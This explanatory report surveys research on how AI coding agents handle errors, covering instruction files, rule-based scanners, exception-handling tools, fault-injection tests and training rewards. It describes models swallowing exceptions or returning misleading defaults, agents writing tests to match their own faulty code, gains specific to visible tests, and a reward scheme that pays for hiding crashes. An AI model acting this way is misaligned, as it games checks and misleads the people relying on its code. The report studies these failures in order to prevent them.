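Research on instruction files in general is moderately encouraging. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises studies which found that agents follow explicit instructions well, but less closely as a session goes on. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that code written after a project adopts an instruction file tends to match the file's rules, such as those on naming. This is weaker evidence, because the project may have followed the same conventions before writing them down.

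Long instruction files also have drawbacks. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study in which instruction files tended to lower task success and raised the cost of running the model by more than 20%. Other studies found that the files helped or made no difference. A rule also has no effect if the agent never reads it. In one study described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents that received no reminder opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs. A rule on error handling therefore belongs in the file the tool loads automatically.

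Some programmers also ask the agent to reread its changes and replace any placeholder value returned after a failure with a descriptive exception. They reason that a model may break a rule while writing code but find the violation on rereading. Anthropic recommends a similar cycle of drafting, reviewing and refining, and says that asking for a self-check reliably catches errors in code. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and may waste time if told to.

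Nobody seems to have measured how a second pass affects error handling. It could do harm, as it did when GPT-5.2 tried to repair its own programs in Pan and colleagues' study, although searching for invented defaults is a much narrower task.

### Checking the code from outside

A programmer can also turn a rule into an automatic check. For example, a script could reject any change that adds `except Exception` without raising the exception again. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 88.3% compliance with ContextCov, a system that converts written rules into such checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. These figures cover project rules in general, not error handling in particular.

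Automatic checks achieve little if the code can include exemptions from them, and almost all of Pollypm's swallowed exceptions had such exemptions. Checks that match fixed patterns also capture little context. A script can find a handler that returns 0, but it can't easily determine whether 0 would mislead the caller.

Parris found that one model reviewer reported far fewer problems than his rule-based scanner, although a model might understand the context better. He gave MiniMax M2 the same list of checks as the scanner and ran both on code from the largest of his six company systems.

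| Code | Files | Scanner's findings | Model's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole repository | 1,124 | 3,297 | 0 |
| Runtime engine | 28 | 222 | 5 |
| Programming interface | 58 | 250 | 6 |
| Three files, one at a time | 3 | 89 | 6 |

Readers can learn almost nothing about the model's judgement from the first row, because the repository was too long for the prompt and the model saw only part of it. Parris's headline ratio of 44 to 1 matches the ratio for the runtime engine alone, and he confirms that the prompt was complete only for the three single files. The ratio for those files is about 15 to 1.

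Even that ratio exaggerates the disagreement. In one of the three files, the scanner reported 34 findings and the model reported 6, but they agreed on five of the seven checks that the scanner marked as failed. The scanner counts every matching line, while the model may have listed roughly one problem per check. In the other two files, though, the model marked as passed all 15 checks that the scanner marked as failed.

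Nobody established whether the scanner or the model was right, and some of the patterns that the scanner flags are harmless in context. One of the disputed files handles start-up, where it may be reasonable for a program to catch a failure and continue, for instance if an optional feature is unavailable. The model missed nothing if the only real faults were the five checks that both marked as failed, but it missed 77% of the faults if all 22 were real. Researchers could find out which was right by causing each failure and checking whether the calling code is notified.

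### Tools that write exception handlers

Several research groups have built tools that add error handling to existing code. Zhang and colleagues' tool, Seeker, divides the job among five agents:

- the Planner splits the code into units of up to 200 lines
- the Detector marks lines that could fail
- the Predator looks up matching exceptions in a reference collection of 433 Java exception types
- the Ranker scores each exception by its likelihood and by how well the suggested response fits
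- the Handler rewrites the code

Seeker was tested with GPT-4o on 750 pieces of Java code from real projects. A language model judged 92% of Seeker's handlers good, compared with 24% for a plain prompt. Seeker caught the right kind of exception 79% of the time, compared with 8% for the plain prompt. Without the reference collection, 46% of Seeker's handlers were judged good.

None of these measures involves causing a failure. They compare the result with what human programmers wrote, or ask an automated reviewer for an opinion. One of Seeker's own examples suggests what they can miss. The original code trims a piece of text, and Java raises an exception if the text is missing. Seeker changes it to this:

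```java
try {
  trimmed = str.trim();
} catch (NullPointerException e) {
  System.err.println("NullPointer");
  return;
}
```

The handler is narrow, which is better than a broad catch, but it swallows an exception in code that used to fail fast. The function now prints a word to a log and returns as if it had finished, so the caller can't tell that anything failed.

The example follows from how Zhang and colleagues define good practice. They accept only `try`/`catch` blocks, reasoning that a caller must eventually catch any exception that a function passes up. That is often true, but the caller may be the only part of the program with enough information to handle the failure.

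In a more practical test, Seeker resolved 26% of 50 real bug reports about exception handling, compared with 19% for an ordinary coding agent using the same model. The difference is three or four bugs.

Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CATCHALL* that a handler has to suit the rest of the project. Given Java code that needs a handler, their tool, CatchAll, first traces the functions the code depends on, across several files if necessary. It then predicts the exception using a table, built from thousands of Android projects, that links functions to the exceptions programmers catch around them. Finally, it finds the 20 most similar handlers in other projects, has a model extract their common pattern, and fills in that pattern for the new code.

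Tao and colleagues compared CatchAll with six earlier approaches, including Seeker and KPC, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. KPC repeatedly checks code against documentation, and in their tests it always re-raised the exception. The table shows their GPT-4o results alongside the model verdicts from the Seeker study.

| Measure | Plain prompt | KPC | Seeker | CatchAll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker study: a model judges the handler good | 24% | 27% | 92% | not tested |
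| CatchAll study: passes a test that triggers the exception | 13% | 9% | 15% | 29% |
| CatchAll study: does the same kind of thing as the human handler | 46.8% | 18.2% | 43.3% | 60.1% |

Seeker's large advantage over a plain prompt almost disappeared when another team ran its handlers. The tasks differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to distrust scores that a model assigns. The tests that trigger exceptions are the best of these measures, though they covered only 100 cases from four projects. CatchAll's lead over the plain prompt probably isn't due to chance, but its lead over the strongest competitor, a general code-completion method that scored 25%, easily could be.

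The metric in the last row of the table can reward handlers that hide errors. It sorts each handler's actions into types such as logging, retrying, returning and raising again, then divides the number of types that the human and AI handlers share by the number that appear in either. If the human handler logs an error and returns a default, an AI handler that does the same scores 1. An AI handler that logs the error and raises it again scores 0.33, because it shares one type out of three.

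Exception handlers written by people are a poor standard. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 62.91% of exception-handling blocks had faults such as catching overly broad exception types. A tool that learns from these blocks can learn their faults. CatchAll's instructions to the model even include a sample pattern that logs the exception and assigns a default fallback.

In Tao and colleagues' main example, from the WordPress app for Android, CatchAll correctly traced an exception through three files to a text field. Its handler then fetched the text of the user's post in another way and replaced a missing result with ordinary text. The user loses nothing if the second method works, but if it also fails, the app might treat the post as blank without reporting an error. Tao and colleagues regard KPC's handler, which raises the exception again, as inferior because it doesn't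 recover.

### Adding exceptions instead of catching them

*Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ExCoder, a tool that adds code that raises exceptions. A programmer supplies a Java method and one or more tests for the cases where it should fail. In one example, a fax service loses important information if a program starts it twice, so the test starts the service twice and checks for an exception.

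ExCoder collects the names of variables and functions that the new code can use, and works out how to create the required exception. It also runs the tests to see which lines they reach and which exceptions already occur. A model then uses this information to rewrite the method.

To test ExCoder, Zhong and colleagues took 304 methods from 75 projects, removed the code that raised exceptions, and asked five models to restore it. The baseline prompt contained only the method and its tests. An attempt succeeded if the code passed the developers' tests for both failures and normal use. On the first attempt, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B succeeded 73.4% of the time with the baseline prompt and 85.9% with ExCoder. GPT-5 Mini's success rate rose from 82.7% to 95.0%.

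These scores are a better measure of error reporting than similarity to a human handler, because a method fails if it returns a default where the test requires an exception. But the tests cover only a few of the ways a method can go wrong. When the researchers added automatically generated tests, ExCoder's success rates fell to 75.7% for Qwen and 77.3% for GPT-5 Mini.

When Qwen was allowed up to four rounds to repair its code, its score on the developers' tests rose by 10 points, to 96.0%, but its score with the extra tests rose by only 3 points. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to the tests whose results the model could see.

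Zhong and colleagues also compared Qwen's passing versions with the original code. Qwen and ExCoder produced a version that passed the developers' tests for 263 methods, and for 198 of these, a passing version behaved like the original. Among the other 65, about 41 raised exceptions in too few cases, about 8 raised them in too many, and the rest had other faults.

In a library for the blogging site Tumblr, for instance, a video post may have an embed code or a video file, but not both. The test set the embed code to "something", added a file and expected an exception. Qwen's version raised the exception, but it also treated an empty embed code as no code, which the original did not. The test could not detect this difference because it did not include an empty embed code.

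Two experienced Java programmers and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, made these comparisons. They agreed closely, scoring 0.77 to 0.87 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A model reviewer can therefore be useful when it has a correct version to compare with, which Parris's reviewer did not have.

### What a programming language can enforce

Some languages make it harder to ignore an error. Java's compiler does this for certain exceptions, but it does not check rules such as "do not start this service twice". After Zhong and colleagues removed the exception code from their 304 methods, 266 still compiled. Of the 38 that did not, 34 lacked a return value in one branch and only 4 had an exception that the code neither caught nor declared.

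In Rust, a function that may fail usually returns a `Result`, which contains either a value or an error. The programmer has to deal with both possibilities before using the value:

```rust
let price = read_price(item)?;
let price = read_price(item).unwrap_or(0);
```

The line with `?` passes any error to the caller. The line with `unwrap_or(0)` replaces the error with 0, and the compiler accepts it. Rust therefore stops a programmer from forgetting the error, but the programmer can still hide it. That choice is easy to see in review, because searching for `unwrap_or` is easier than finding every Python exception handler that returns a plausible number.

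No study seems to have compared how often models hide errors in languages with and without such rules. None of the three languages in Parris's comparison requires programmers to catch or declare exceptions. In related work, *Leveraging the Scala type system for secure LLM-generated code* (Sternfeld et al., 2025) found that asking models for more secure code often failed, while a process that made them use Scala's types to enforce safety rules substantially reduced vulnerabilities from unchecked or malicious input. The results don't cover error handling.

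A strict compiler could also lead agents to hide errors. If an agent's goal is to make the code compile, the quickest way in Java is an empty `catch` block, and `unwrap_or(0)` is nearly as quick in Rust. Strict languages therefore work best with tests that check what the code does after a failure.

### A failure-path test for the shop

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how a program responds. For the shop, a programmer doesn't need to switch off a real database. The test can replace the function that reads the price table with one that always fails:

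```python
def test_outage_reaches_caller(monkeypatch):
    def broken_read(item):
        raise ConnectionError("database down")

    monkeypatch.setattr(shop, "read_from_price_table", broken_read)

    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        shop.get_price("kettle")
```

The last two lines make the test pass only if `get_price` raises a `ConnectionError`, so the version that returns 0 fails. Removing the `try` block is enough to make the test pass.

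This test is stricter than it needs to be, because it also rejects a version that returns the last known price and marks it as old. A test of the whole checkout can allow for that by requiring only that the shop place no order at an unconfirmed price. The programmer also needs tests for normal use. Suppose a model, trying to be careful, adds these lines to `get_price`:

```python
if not price:
    raise ValueError("No price found")
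```

Python treats 0 as false, so the function now refuses to sell free items. The table shows how four versions would behave, assuming the checkout waits for confirmation when a price is marked as old.

| Version of `get_price` | Kettle costs 24.00 | Free sticker costs 0 | Outage: `get_price` raises an exception | Outage: checkout places no order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the exception up | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
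| Returns 0 after a failure | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Returns an old price, marked as old | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Also rejects a price of 0 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Only the free sticker exposes the version that stops too easily. In ExCoder's results, code that raised exceptions too rarely was about five times as common as code that raised them too often. That ratio could change if programmers or developers pushed models hard to raise errors. An instruction to fail early might lead a model to write code that takes down a whole product page because the list of recommended items did not load.

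Fault injection takes a lot of work in larger programs. A program that calls 20 outside services, each of which can time out, deny access or return incomplete data, needs 60 tests to cover each failure once. Incomplete data raises no exception, so the tests for it must also check whether the program detects that something is missing. Failures that occur together, like those of Amazon's caches, require additional tests.

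A coding agent can write many of these tests, but it may write them to match its own code. If its code returns 0 after an outage, it could add a test that expects 0. It is safer for a person to decide what the program should do in each failure, or for a different model to write the tests from a description of the program without seeing the code.

### Failure-path tests in training

Developers could use the same kind of test when they train a model. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training rewards, finds that methods for generating code generally base the reward on whether the program works when run. Developers could add failure-path tests without a new kind of reward. The tests would reward error reporting only if enough of them required an exception to outweigh those that a fallback value passes by luck.

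Some rewards would need changes beyond extra tests. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), the part of the reward for working code gives a program 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without a runtime error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. Passing all the tests adds the remaining 0.4. A program that crashes before printing anything gets 0.2, while one that swallows the error and prints a wrong answer gets 0.6, so hiding the crash adds as much to the reward as passing all the tests.

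With ten tests, each is worth only 0.04, so a single failure-path test would barely affect the score. The developer would also have to count an expected exception as a success, or the program could lose points for raising it. This reward makes sense for short programs that read input and print an answer, where a crash is nearly always a mistake, but it would be a poor choice for `get_price`.

Training would require many failure-path tests, and generated ones can be wrong. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) states that synthetic tests inevitably contain errors and proposes a more tolerant reward. For error handling, a wrong test might require an exception where a default is correct, and training on it could make the model stop too readily. Better test generators may help. In *ATGen* (2025), a code model learned more from a specially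 trained generator's tests than from a baseline generator's, although neither set was designed for error handling.

More tasks could be made the way Zhong and colleagues built their dataset. They took real methods, removed the code that raises exceptions and kept the developers' own tests, which the original code is known to pass. Their full collection has only 518 methods and 934 tests of exceptional behaviour, but the removal is automatic and would work on many more projects. The collection includes only methods that should raise exceptions, so a developer would need to add tasks in which the program should continue, such as showing a product page without its recommendations.

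No one appears to have published results from training a model on such a mixture. A study would need to test whether the trained model's new programs report more of their failures without also stopping more often when they should continue.
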